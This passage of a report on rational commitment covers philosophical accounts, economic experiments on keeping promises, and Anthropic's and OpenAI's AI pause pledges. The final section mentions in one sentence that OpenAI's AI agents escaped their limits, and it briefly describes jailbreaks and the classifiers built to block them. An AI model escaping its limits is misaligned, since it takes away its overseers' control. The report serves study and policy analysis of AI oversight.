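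Bratman instead asks how the person would feel when the plan is over. As Holton explains the view, sticking with a resolution is rational only if she would then be glad she had stuck with it and would regret it if she had not. The woman in the example resolves in January to save 300 but wants to spend it in December. If by the following January she would be glad to have saved it and sorry to have spent it, she should save it whatever she wants in December, and on this point Bratman differs from the sophisticated chooser.

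The woman with the toxin fails the condition. Once the day of illness is over, she will wish she had skipped it, because she will have the million either way. She might be pleased with the plan as a whole, which has made her 999,000 richer. But Bratman compares sticking with the plan to dropping it at the last moment, whereas Gauthier compares sticking with it to never having adopted it. Bratman also holds that people shouldn't form an intention they believe they ought to abandon when the time comes. So the woman can't rationally intend to drink, and she doesn't get the money. By the same reasoning, the hitchhiker stays in the desert unless he is someone who would later be ashamed of having cheated the driver. That shame would be an ordinary inner penalty for cheating.

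In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman also defends habits of not reopening settled questions, because people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with each other. This doesn't give the woman a reason to drink either. It is good advice for someone who would have to work through a difficult decision again, but she has all morning and can see at once that not drinking would be better for her.

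Holton doubts that regret is the right test. His example is Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and vows undying commitment to whichever of them he is with. All three can see that he should commit to one and stay with her. But if Yuri is easily contented, he won't regret breaking the commitment, and if he is never contented, he will regret keeping it. Either way the regret condition fails, although sticking to his choice is clearly sensible. Hinchman offers another counterexample and thinks the test should be whether the person can trust herself. Both objections seem fair. How much people regret depends on their temperament as well as on whether they chose well, and never regretting anything doesn't give a borrower less reason to repay.

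### Ted, who can win the money

Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, questions Kavka's explanation of why the woman can't win. He imagines a man, Ted, whom an evil genius forces to drink any nonlethal toxin near him. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he will drink the toxin anyway, so he might as well intend to. He also never loses an intention without a reason to drop it, and he has none here because dropping it wouldn't spare him the illness. So Ted forms the intention and wins the million, although he has no reason to drink.

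If Ted's case is possible, people can intend to do something without having a reason to do it. Mele thinks ordinary people can't intend to drink the toxin because they are convinced that they won't even try, and nobody can intend what she is sure she won't attempt. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, agrees that Ted can win but explains it by motive. Ted knows that the intention itself will be his motive in the afternoon, while ordinary people expect to have none.

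Mele's account implies that a woman who had always carried out her decisions, however silly, might be able to win, because she could predict from experience that she would drink and so could intend to. This doesn't make it rational for her to drink. Ted loses nothing by keeping his commitment, since he would have been ill anyway, but she loses 1,000 by keeping hers. Kavka's general claim about intentions may therefore be wrong, but his puzzle about rational commitment remains, and Gauthier still has to show that her drinking would be rational.

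### A good plan with a bad step

Levy thinks a rational plan can contain an irrational step. He accepts that intending to drink and then drinking is better than turning the offer down, but he denies that the drinking itself is rational. His main argument is that Gauthier doesn't treat plans and acts alike. Gauthier judges the plan by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative plan, so he should judge the act by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative act. By that standard drinking is irrational, because it causes a day of pain that not drinking would avoid.

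Gauthier replies that no one can adopt the sequence Levy recommends, in which the woman forms the intention and then changes her mind, as a plan. He is right about midnight, when she has to form the intention, but by the afternoon she already has the money and can decline to drink without having planned to.

Levy points out that a belief can be useful and still false, so drinking doesn't become rational just because the woman profits from believing it is. Gauthier's better reply is that acts and beliefs have different standards. He agrees with Levy about beliefs, because their truth doesn't depend on anyone's aims. But he thinks the only standard for acts is how well the person's aims are served. Someone who judges each act separately sometimes serves her aims badly, and he considers that a fault in her way of judging.

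Levy's position is still consistent, as Gauthier more or less admits. One can hold that it is rational to become someone who will act irrationally. On this view, which Gauthier suspects was Parfit's, the hitchhiker should want to be the kind of man who pays, and should also think that paying is a mistake. Gauthier finds it perverse to call a way of thinking rational if people do better by escaping it. That is a reason to prefer his account, but it doesn't refute Levy's.

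### Taking the commitment back

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that Gauthier's theory doesn't even support keeping assurances. In the desert, the hitchhiker benefits from being disposed to pay the driver. Once he is home, a different disposition would serve him better. If he should always have whatever disposition best serves his aims, he should then switch and keep the money. The driver can foresee this, so she won't stop for him.

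Gauthier answered in correspondence that a man whose commitments lapsed in this way wouldn't be deliberating in the most advantageous way, since people would know his commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees but objects that Gauthier hasn't described a way of deliberating that avoids the problem, because the hitchhiker's desires stay the same and keep giving him a reason to switch.

His own proposal is that the hitchhiker, while still in the desert, should change his desires so that he cares more about keeping his promise than about the 1,000. At home he pays because he wants to, and he has no reason to switch back, since his new desires would make that a loss. In this report's terms, he raises *h* above *g* before the driver looks at him. This avoids the problem, but only by giving up the idea that a person can keep a commitment against her own preferences. It also assumes that people can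 change what they care about when doing so would benefit them. Kavka's billionaire would presumably count some ways of doing this as tricks, and few people could change their desires in the time it takes a car to stop.

MacIntosh also thinks Gauthier was wrong to give up threats. Suppose an enemy will certainly attack a country unless its leader threatens to retaliate, and the attack would do 1,000 units of harm. A sincere threat would cut the chance of attack to 1 per cent, but retaliating would add 2,000 units. The expected harm is 30 units with the threat and 1,000 without it. On Gauthier's test the leader can't make the threat, because if it failed, retaliating would raise the total harm from 1,000 units to 3,000. So a leader who wants above all to prevent harm has to accept an attack that she could almost certainly have deterred.

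Suppose next that she could have herself brainwashed into wanting revenge. Arranging this seems rational because it would reduce the expected harm, yet it would leave her with an intention that Gauthier counts as irrational. MacIntosh concludes that Gauthier's theory is incoherent. Gauthier had already conceded part of this in 1994, when he wrote that no account of rational deliberation can guarantee that a person's life goes best as judged from every point in time, and accepted that some beneficial threats would be unavailable. His concession explains why he forgoes the benefit of such threats, but it doesn't resolve the conflict over the brainwashing.

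### Choosing a policy

Some decision theories have the agent choose a policy for every situation she might face, so she never has to ask whether an earlier commitment still binds her. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed one of these, functional decision theory, in 2017. It treats a decision as the output of a procedure and recommends the output with the best results, given that other people may have predicted it. At his front door, the hitchhiker reasons that if his way of deciding led him to refuse to pay, the driver would have predicted this and left him in the desert. Paying is therefore worth 999,000 and refusing is worth nothing, so he pays.

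Causal decision theory, a standard rival, evaluates an act only by its effects. Paying can't bring about a ride that is already over, so under this theory the passenger should keep the money.

In functional decision theory, the hitchhiker's promise has very little bearing on whether he should pay. If the driver can predict him and will take him only if he is going to pay, he should pay even if he never said that he would. His reason for paying is that she could predict what he would do, whereas McClennen and Gauthier trace it to the plan he adopted or the assurance he gave in the desert.

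The argument therefore depends on how good the prediction is. Suppose the driver judges correctly with probability *q*, whether or not he is going to pay. A man who pays can expect *q* × 999,000, and a man who refuses can expect (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version *q* is 0.99, which gives 989,010 for paying and 10,000 for refusing. In general, if the ride is worth *R* and costs *c*, paying is the better policy when

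*q* > *R*/(2*R* − *c*)

The driver's accuracy, *q*, has to be only just above one half if the ride is worth a million, but more than 0.75 if it is worth 1,500. Wapner (2024), who works through the toxin offer with a scanner that makes mistakes, reports estimates that present lie detection is 70 to 80 per cent accurate. A driver that accurate would make paying worthwhile if the man's life were at stake, but might not if he only wanted to avoid a long walk.

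The driver's judgement also has to depend on what the hitchhiker will actually decide. If she picks up anyone with an honest face, an honest-looking hitchhiker gets the ride whether or not he would pay, so even someone who chooses by policy should keep the money. Levy's objection applies to these theories too. The hitchhiker knows he is home, yet he gives up 1,000 because of a possibility that he knows didn't happen. A defender can answer only that people who reason as he does are the ones who get home.

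Under policy-choosing theories, the leader in the earlier example should also retaliate after the threat has failed, because the policy of threatening retaliation has an expected loss of 30, compared with a loss of 1,000 for doing nothing. These figures assume that the enemy responds to threats, but Gauthier points out that the rational response to someone who makes threats may be a policy of resisting them. Against an enemy with that policy, the threat doesn't prevent the attack and only adds the harm of retaliation.

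### Rational agents and actual people

Levy and Gauthier both accept that people who will carry out a beneficial commitment do better than those who won't, provided others can read their intentions well enough. They disagree about whether carrying it out is rational once the benefit is in hand. Further examples probably won't settle this, because Levy and Gauthier can each describe any example in their own terms.

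Gauthier confines his argument to cases in which sincerity serves a person better than deception, and actual people may not be in that position. He grants that a lie sometimes works, and a hitchhiker who can fool the driver doesn't need to be resolute. Some people do carry out plans just because they made them, and Rudy-Hiller mentions people who act out of sheer wilfulness. But he doesn't regard them as models of rationality, and the argument doesn't show how common they are.

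It is also hard to tell whether someone keeps a promise because she is resolute or because she would feel guilty about breaking it. Kavka could stipulate that guilt plays no part in his story, but we can't do that with real borrowers. The two motives should still lead to different conduct when a promise turns out badly. Someone who applies Gauthier's test to each promise will keep one that has left her better off than if she had never made it, and break one that has left her worse off. Someone who would feel guilty about breaking her word has a reason to keep both. If people often keep promises that have left them worse off, guilt is the more likely explanation, though a general policy of keeping one's word could account for some of these cases.

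## Experiments on promises that carry no penalty

Experimenters can remove most of the outside penalties for breaking a promise by pairing strangers who never learn each other's names or deal with each other again, and letting them make promises that nobody will enforce. If people who promised still do the promised act more often than similar people who made no promise, experimenters can try to find out what motivates them.

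### Talk and fines among people who share a resource

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker ran group experiments to test Hobbes's doubts about words. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom 2002) reviews the results. In each round, eight people each divided 10 or 25 tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared one that, like a fishery, returned less per token as the group put more in. The group did best with 36 tokens in the shared investment. If everyone considered only their own earnings, the group would put in 64 and get 39 per cent of the best possible yield.

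Groups whose members had 25 tokens each and could not talk earned 21 per cent of the maximum yield. Groups that talked face to face once, then made their decisions anonymously, earned 55 per cent, and groups that talked before every round earned 73 per cent. Nobody enforced their agreements. The defection rate was 25 per cent in groups that talked once and 13 per cent in those that talked before every round. When members had only 10 tokens each, and so less to gain by cheating, talking before every round raised the yield from 34 to 99 per cent.

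Fines without talk did much worse. When people could pay a fee to fine each other but could not speak, the yield rose from 21 to 37 per cent, but fees and fines reduced it to 9 per cent. Groups that talked once and could also fine each other ended with 67 per cent after costs. Those that talked and then voted for a system of fines ended with 90 per cent and had a defection rate of 4 per cent. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a similar experiment in which non-binding agreements also helped, but fines added nothing, even when people could also make agreements.

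These results count against the idea that agreements need a government behind them. But Hume would have expected the results, because the groups went on playing together. If a group found more tokens in the shared investment than its members had agreed to, they could scold one another before the next round or stop holding back. The agreement itself seems to have mattered, and not only because talking let people work out the best plan. Ostrom cites a study in which Moir told participants the best plan, and this changed what they did only in the next round. But the game can't separate people's discomfort at breaking the agreement from their concern about spoiling later rounds.

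### A promise between strangers

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired 460 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, for a game that each pair played once. Player A could stay out, which gave both players $5, or go in and let player B decide the outcome. B could then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid A $12 unless it came up 1. The roll was worth $10 to A on average. If A went in and got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had chosen not to roll or the die had come up 1.

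Without messages, 44 per cent of 45 Bs chose to roll. When B could first send A a written note, 67 per cent of 42 did. When A could send the note instead, 39 per cent of 46 Bs rolled, so friendly contact probably does not explain the increase. In a second version, where staying out paid each player $7, notes from B raised the share from 25 per cent of 48 Bs to 49 per cent of 49.

Across the two versions, 79 per cent of the 48 Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of the 43 who could have promised but didn't. Some of this gap could be selection, since the Bs chose whether to promise. As with the Philippine savings accounts, it is safer to compare everyone who could send a note with everyone who could not. In the first group 57 per cent rolled, and in the second 34 per cent. If notes without a promise had no effect, that whole difference comes from the Bs who promised, and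 promising raised their rate by about 43 points. This estimate is rough, because Charness and Dufwenberg ran each version of the game in separate sessions, but it suggests that selection accounts for little of the gap between Bs who promised and Bs who didn't.

The promises also made it sensible for A to go in. If she went in after receiving a promise, she could expect about $7.50 in the first version and $8.30 in the second, more than she would have got by staying out. When nobody could send notes, she could expect only $4.40 and $2.50 from going in.

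### Guilt at disappointing someone, or a cost of breaking one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt aversion. On this theory people feel bad about giving others less than those others expected, and a promise works by raising what they expect. Let *x* be the chance of a roll that B thinks A is counting on, and let *α* be what it would cost B, in dollars, to disappoint an A who was certain he would roll. His guilt at not rolling is then *αx*, and he rolls if

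*αx* ≥ 4

Suppose *α* is 6. If B thinks A sees an even chance that he will roll (*x* = 0.5), his guilt from keeping the money is equivalent to losing $3, and he keeps it. If his promise raises *x* to 0.8, the guilt is equivalent to losing $4.80, and he rolls. In Ellingsen and Johannesson's rival explanation, people have a taste for keeping their word, so breaking the promise directly lowers B's utility, whatever A expects.

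To test their theory, Charness and Dufwenberg asked the Bs to guess how likely the As who went in had thought a roll was, and paid $5 for a close guess. In every version, Bs who rolled guessed higher than Bs who didn't. In the first version with notes from B, the averages were 73 and 45 per cent. Guilt aversion predicts this, but so does the rival theory if a B who means to keep his promise assumes that A can tell.

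The guesses also seem too close together for guilt aversion to explain the effect of promising. Bs who promised guessed 63 per cent on average, and those who didn't guessed 55. Raising *x* from 0.55 to 0.63 changes the choice only of people whose *α* is between about $6.30 and $7.30. To produce a difference of 40 points or more, about two-fifths of all Bs would need an *α* in that one-dollar range. However, the guesses may understate the change, because they were about As in general, and a B may have thought his promise had raised his own A's hopes by much more.

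The two motives can also operate together. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, set out a model that includes both and adds a third: a person may mind disappointing an expectation more if his own promise created it. Suppose a promise raises the other person's expectation from *x*₀ to *x*₁. In a simplified form of their model, the inner cost that the promise adds is

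*h* = *α*(*x*₁ − *x*₀) + *β* + *γx*₁

The first term is B's ordinary guilt at the extra disappointment. The guilt that B would have felt anyway, *αx*₀, belongs in the existing incentive *e*. The second term, *β*, is B's dislike of breaking a promise in itself, and the third is B's added sensitivity to expectations that B created. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, promising can change all three terms at once, so we can't tell from the game which of them matters.

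### Switching partners after the promise

Vanberg held recipients' expectations steady by switching some partners after promises had been made. He recruited 192 students in Jena, Germany, who each played eight rounds, never with the same person twice. In each round, two students exchanged short messages by computer, and 79 per cent promised to roll. The computer then picked one student in each pair to decide whether to roll, and gave half of these deciders a new partner from another pair. The payoffs were the same as before, but in euros, and no one had the option of staying out. The deciders knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received. The recipients knew only that a switch was possible. A recipient who had been promised a roll therefore had the same reason to expect one whether or not the decider had made that promise.

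Deciders who had promised to roll behaved as follows:

| Who would receive the money | Share who rolled | Average guess at the recipient's confidence (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 73% | 0.80 |
| A stranger with a promise from someone else | 54% | 0.76 |
| A stranger without a promise | 52% | 0.62 |

The first two rates differ by 19 points, and in all six sessions deciders rolled more often for the person they had promised. If promises worked only by raising expectations, these rates should be about equal, since the small difference between the guesses could easily be chance. The last two rates were almost the same, although guilt aversion predicts a clear difference between them, because the deciders knew that a stranger who had received a promise expected more.

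Selection can't explain the 19 points either. Everyone in the table had promised, and chance decided who kept their partner. Those who promised also didn't seem more generous, since they rolled for strangers about as often as those who hadn't promised. If 54 of every 100 would have rolled without having promised their partner anything, then about one in four of those who kept their promises (19 of 73) did so because they had promised. This estimate is too low if some deciders felt that their promise to one person obliged them to roll for anyone.

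### Expectations that one has raised oneself

Vanberg's comparison does not rule out one part of the guilt explanation. People may feel guilty only about hopes they have raised themselves, and someone else had raised the stranger's hopes. Switching partners therefore shows that the sum of *β* and *γx*₁ is above zero, but not how much each term contributes.

The economist Florian Ederer and the legal scholar Alexander Stremitzer raised this objection in 2017. *Exploring Image Motivation in Promise Keeping* (Grubiak, 2019) reports that they used an unreliable random device to vary what people could expect, and found evidence that guilt helps explain why people keep promises. Their experiment did not switch partners, so they could not compare the effect of guilt with that of a direct aversion to breaking a promise.

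Di Bartolomeo and colleagues combined the two designs in 2019 by setting the chance of a switch in partners at either 25 or 75 per cent. Expectations were lower at 75 per cent, because a promise is worth less to someone who will probably end up with a different partner. Grubiak reports that people kept their promises equally often in both cases, which supports the view that people dislike breaking a promise in itself. But higher expectations made people more cooperative, apart from any effect of promising, so guilt seems to play some part too.

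Mischkowski and colleagues used an imaginary case to avoid the difficulty of controlling expectations. They asked people to suppose that they had told a seller they would buy her product and then found it cheaper elsewhere. Some had promised to buy it, while others had said it was a plan, not a promise. A neutral third party then told them whether the seller was certain they would buy, thought the chances were even, or was certain they would not. People said they were more likely to buy if they had promised, and if the seller expected them to. The seller's expectation made more difference to those who had promised.

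The most useful answers are about the seller who is certain that the buyer won't come back. Like the lender who has written off his loan, she can't be disappointed, so of the three terms only *β* remains. People still said that a promise would make them more likely to buy. This counts against a motive based strictly on Scanlon's theory, in which a promise matters only through the expectation it creates. But people could describe themselves as keeping promises without giving anything up, and those who had said "this is not a promise" may have felt freer than if they had said nothing about it. Vanberg's students had real money at stake, so their choices are better evidence for a direct cost of breaking a promise.

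### When promising always pays

Chance decided who changed partners in Vanberg's experiment, but his students chose whether to promise. Woike and Kanngiesser (2019), in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, designed an offer that almost anyone would accept. Workers recruited online in the United States could take 5 cents, or take 15 cents and promise to give back 5 at the end of an unrelated survey. Workers who kept the promise ended up with 10 cents and those who broke it with 15, so both earned more than workers who didn't promise. The researchers told everyone that keeping the money would have no bad consequences.

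Of the 568 workers in this first study, some had to type "I promise" and others only had to click on a promise already written out. Most workers in both groups took the larger sum. Of those who did, 95 per cent in the typing group and 94 per cent in the clicking group repaid at least 5 cents. In a control group, which could take the 15 cents and freely choose what to give back, 33 per cent repaid that much. Selection can explain very little of this difference, because even if every worker who turned down the offer to type a promise would have broken it, about 80 per cent of the whole typing group would have repaid, compared with 31 per cent of the control group.

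Another group took the 15 cents knowing that the researchers would ask for 5 back, but nobody mentioned a promise. Of this group, 74 per cent repaid, so about two-thirds of the difference in repayment between the control group and those who typed a promise appears without the word "promise". Accepting money on stated terms is perhaps already close to promising, as Scanlon would say. Workers in this group mostly gave the same reasons for repaying as those who had promised: norms or the agreement they had made.

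Probably few workers worried about disappointing a research team over 5 cents, so these results also favour the view that people dislike breaking a promise in itself. In a second study, 846 workers reported how they felt afterwards. Those who kept the money reported more negative feelings than those who repaid, by 4.5 points on the researchers' scale after a promise but only 2.2 without one. This is about as close as any of these experiments comes to measuring the dislike itself, though the difference between the two gaps was only just significant (*p* = 0.047).

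Woike and Kanngiesser also paid other people to estimate the results. These participants' average guess for the control group in the first study was 30 per cent, very near the true figure, but they thought only 58 per cent of those who typed a promise would keep it. Many people seem to share Hobbes's low opinion of words, and may therefore turn down promises they could have relied on.

### Who might be watching

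In most of these games the experimenter could see who had broken a promise, so some people may have kept theirs to avoid looking bad. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reran Charness and Dufwenberg's game under a double-blind procedure, designed to remove concern about what an outside observer might think, and found results statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. Vanberg also ran a simpler version of his game without switching, and found that messages raised the share who rolled from 51 to 74 per cent. However, Grubiak mentions a 2013 study by Deck, Servátka and Tucker that found no effect of promises under either a single-blind or a double-blind procedure. Because that study found no effect even when the experimenter could see the choices, it doesn't show that people in the earlier games kept their promises because they were being watched.

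The opinion of the person who received the promise may matter more. Grubiak tested this with 254 students at the University of East Anglia. They chose between keeping £10 while their partner got nothing and taking £6 each. They first had to count the ones in 15 grids of digits, and the computer chose at random for anyone who ran out of time. Some students had five minutes, which was ample, so a partner who got nothing would know that the student was to blame. For the others, the computer could stop the counting at any moment, so a selfish student could let the partner think the computer had chosen. Before they knew which rule would apply, pairs in some sessions could exchange ready-made promises to do their best to share equally.

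When students couldn't exchange messages, the excuse made no real difference, with 21 per cent sharing equally without it and 19 per cent with it. After students exchanged promises, 76 per cent shared equally without the excuse but only 49 per cent with it. The excuse didn't change what students thought their partners expected, so guilt aversion doesn't account for the drop. Grubiak concludes that people dislike being seen to break a promise. This report classes such concern for one's standing as an outside cost. The concern seems to have affected people who would never learn each other's names.

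The effect may be smaller than it looks. Letting students exchange messages raised equal sharing by 38 points without the excuse and by 19 points with it. The difference between these two effects has a standard error of about 12 points, based on a rough calculation from the numbers of students, so chance could have produced much of the difference.

Grubiak also looked for signs that students cared about their self-image. A student who wanted the £10 but didn't want to think of himself as a promise-breaker could count slowly and hope the computer would choose for him. Nobody seems to have done this. Students who had a partner finished in about 103 seconds on average, slightly faster than a comparison group choosing only for themselves. This is weak evidence that students didn't care about their self-image, because the computer rarely stopped anyone early and the trick may not have occurred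 to many students.

In a third study, with 1,001 online workers, Woike and Kanngiesser also offered an excuse for not repaying but found no sign that people abused it. Half of the workers thought of a digit, then saw a random one, and were told to pay nothing back if the two matched. Only they could know whether the digits matched. Counting both those who had promised and those who had not, repayment was 58 per cent without the excuse and 52 per cent with it. Honest players would produce about the same drop, since one in ten would match by chance. Perhaps the students in Norwich cared more because their partners had made them a promise in return, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

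Together, these studies make it hard to argue that *h* is zero or close to it. A direct aversion to breaking one's word explains the results better than guilt alone, though expectations probably also contribute. Some of what looks like an inner aversion may be concern for one's reputation.

### How far the results reach

In the two-person games, people could gain at most about 4 dollars, euros or pounds by breaking a promise, and in Woike and Kanngiesser's studies never more than a dollar. The experiments therefore show only that many people will give up a few dollars to keep their word. The second online study multiplied the amounts by ten, so that a worker gained a dollar instead of 10 cents by breaking the promise. Among workers who understood the terms, the share who repaid fell from 98 to 89 per cent after a promise and from 24 to 11 per cent without one. The promise had at least as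 much effect at the higher stake, but this is weak evidence about a promise that would cost someone a year's income.

Vanberg's and Grubiak's participants were students, but the online workers, whose average age was in the thirties, kept their promises at least as often. Experience may matter more, since the share of deciders who rolled in Vanberg's experiment fell by roughly 2 percentage points with each round. In most of the other experiments, people decided only once, so the results can't show whether someone who has to keep a promise every month gets used to breaking it.

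Promises worked whether they were voluntary or required. Charness and Dufwenberg's players could write whatever they liked, or nothing, while Woike and Kanngiesser's workers had to promise to get the larger sum. Charness and Dufwenberg later found that ready-made promises did less for cooperation than people's own words, but Woike and Kanngiesser point out that the samples were small and probably came from different groups of people. Their own comparison found almost no difference between clicking on a promise and typing one.

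Organisations are a harder case because the person who has to keep an organisation's promise often did not make it. Vanberg's switched deciders were in a slightly similar position. They could see that someone else had made their new partner a promise, but they rolled no more often than for a partner who had received none. Unlike those deciders, an official who inherits a predecessor's promise acts for the same organisation as the person who made it, and may feel bound for that reason.

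## Pause pledges at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that make Claude and ChatGPT, have each published a pause pledge, a statement that the company will stop training or release if its safeguards fall short. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026 but still delayed its next model that autumn. OpenAI's pledge was still in place when it stopped work in August and September, but its AI agents had escaped their limits shortly before. Whether either pledge changed the company's conduct depends on what the company would have done if it had never made one.

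### The pledge of 2023 and the ways out of it

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a policy of this kind. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of capability and the safeguards a model at each level would need. The company would pause development and release if a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

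Anthropic's policy always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic made it much broader in October 2024. Under the new clause, the company might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act.

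Anthropic could also change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose a change, and the board would approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to keep itself accountable. Anthropic did not need the agreement of anyone it had made the promise to, so it could release itself from the pledge.

### The missing definition of ASL-4

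An early dispute over these revisions came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. In internal tests, the model had done better than earlier ones at advising novices on making biological weapons. In 2023, Anthropic had committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". A journalist pointed out that it had released the model without publishing that definition.

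A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did specify which capabilities would require ASL-4. But in 2023 it had also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was approaching those capabilities, and the current policy didn't set these out. Anthropic's list of past versions didn't note the removal of this promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it.

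Anthropic could also argue that the model may never strictly have reached ASL-3. The company said it was using the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and had not established that the model needed them. Whether or not that excuses Anthropic, the 2023 sentence about ASL-4 probably had little effect. Anthropic released the model with the definitions it had, and presumably would have done so without that sentence. The policy is more likely to have brought about the ASL-3 safeguards, because they took a lot of work and were running when Anthropic released the model.

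### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the pause pledge. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems". The earlier language about not training or deploying dangerous models was gone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry. These include safeguards that Anthropic had previously promised to adopt on its own, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft by hostile states. The company now says only that it will "strive to advance these recommendations". It still commits to keeping its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its rivals do.

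Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards, which the company could relax if rivals didn't match them. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals it does not treat as hard commitments. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it went ahead with them. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining commitments.

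Anthropic revised the policy four times in the four and a half months after version 3.0, compared with three times in the 29 months before it. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) dates versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 to 2 April, 29 April and 26 May, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Version 3.4 has the same main parts as version 3.0. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to the rules on redaction and review. A spokesperson quoted in City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* said the company had always expected to revise the policy rapidly.

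### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. In 2023 he had worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to develop the idea of such policies, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He thinks the old policy changed what the company did. His main example is the company's work against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help it is meant to refuse.

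Anthropic screens requests and answers with programs called classifiers. For these to be effective, engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep them cheap to run, and other staff had to deal with annoyed customers and decide who could have an exemption. These people had different managers and priorities, and they didn't all agree about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, only some of them would have prioritized the work, and the models would have been much easier to jailbreak.

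He doesn't think the threat of a pause caused most of this. Everyone knew that the company's leaders had publicly adopted the goal, so anyone who put it at risk met objections. Staff also knew that if they weakened a safeguard, they would have to explain it in the next public report. Part of the pressure came from outside, since the company would have been embarrassed to fall short. But with a written policy, each team also knows what the others are supposed to be doing. Unlike a single borrower, a company with many departments may need a document to coordinate.

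Karnofsky's claim rests on an insider's estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and he wanted to show that policies of this kind can work. But he was crediting the version he was trying to replace. He is less enthusiastic about that version's effect on security. It led to a serious effort to limit how fast data could leave the company's systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal, but he worries that duller and broader security work suffered.

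Karnofsky's main complaint is about the policy's higher levels. Anthropic's leaders thought its models could well reach them within two years, and people understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made an unreasonable judgement. But when a company decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, harsher consequences for crossing it give the company more reason to conclude that it hasn't.

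Anthropic's tests were inconclusive. More than nine months after turning on its ASL-3 safeguards, and after a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological weapons was high, but it couldn't show that the risk was low either. Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that a model would clearly cross.

He also says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. The policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression it was tying itself to the mast like Ulysses, but he thinks companies shouldn't bind themselves to pause while their rivals continue.

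### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the scaling policy bound the company to a mast. He had been asking about a different promise, which he believed Anthropic had once made, not to push forward the state of AI capabilities. Many employees denied that the company had made that promise, but told him that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. The mast image seems to have been common at Anthropic, since Semafor quotes a board member who contrasted version 3.0 of the policy with tying the company "to the mast".

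Habryka's main objection is that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the condition at any time. In his view, the condition that mattered was whether Anthropic's leaders would think a pause was a good idea when the time came, and that was never in the text.

Other critics said that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky thought this was probably partly true, but was surprised by how little anyone could say about who had promised what to whom. If Anthropic knowingly let people count on a pause, then on Scanlon's theory it owed them something even though the text allowed revisions. The text also partly supports the critics, since a reader in 2023 would have found an exception for extreme emergencies but nothing to suggest that the company would drop the pledge because its competitors hadn't made one.

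Karnofsky denies that Anthropic could revise the policy at will. He began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. He also regrets that many people see any loosening of such a policy as dishonourable. One critic replied that this reaction was what enforced the policy. If nobody minds when a company withdraws a voluntary pledge, the company has very little reason to keep it.

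### When revising is cheaper than breaking

Habryka and Karnofsky can both be right, because revising a pledge may cost a company something and still cost less than breaking it. Let *r* be the cost of an open revision, including public anger, lost trust and the work of getting it approved. A company that no longer wants to pause can break its pledge and suffer *a* + *h*, or revise it and suffer *r*, and it will choose whichever is cheaper. So it keeps the pledge only if

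*g* ≤ *e* + min(*a* + *h*, *r*)

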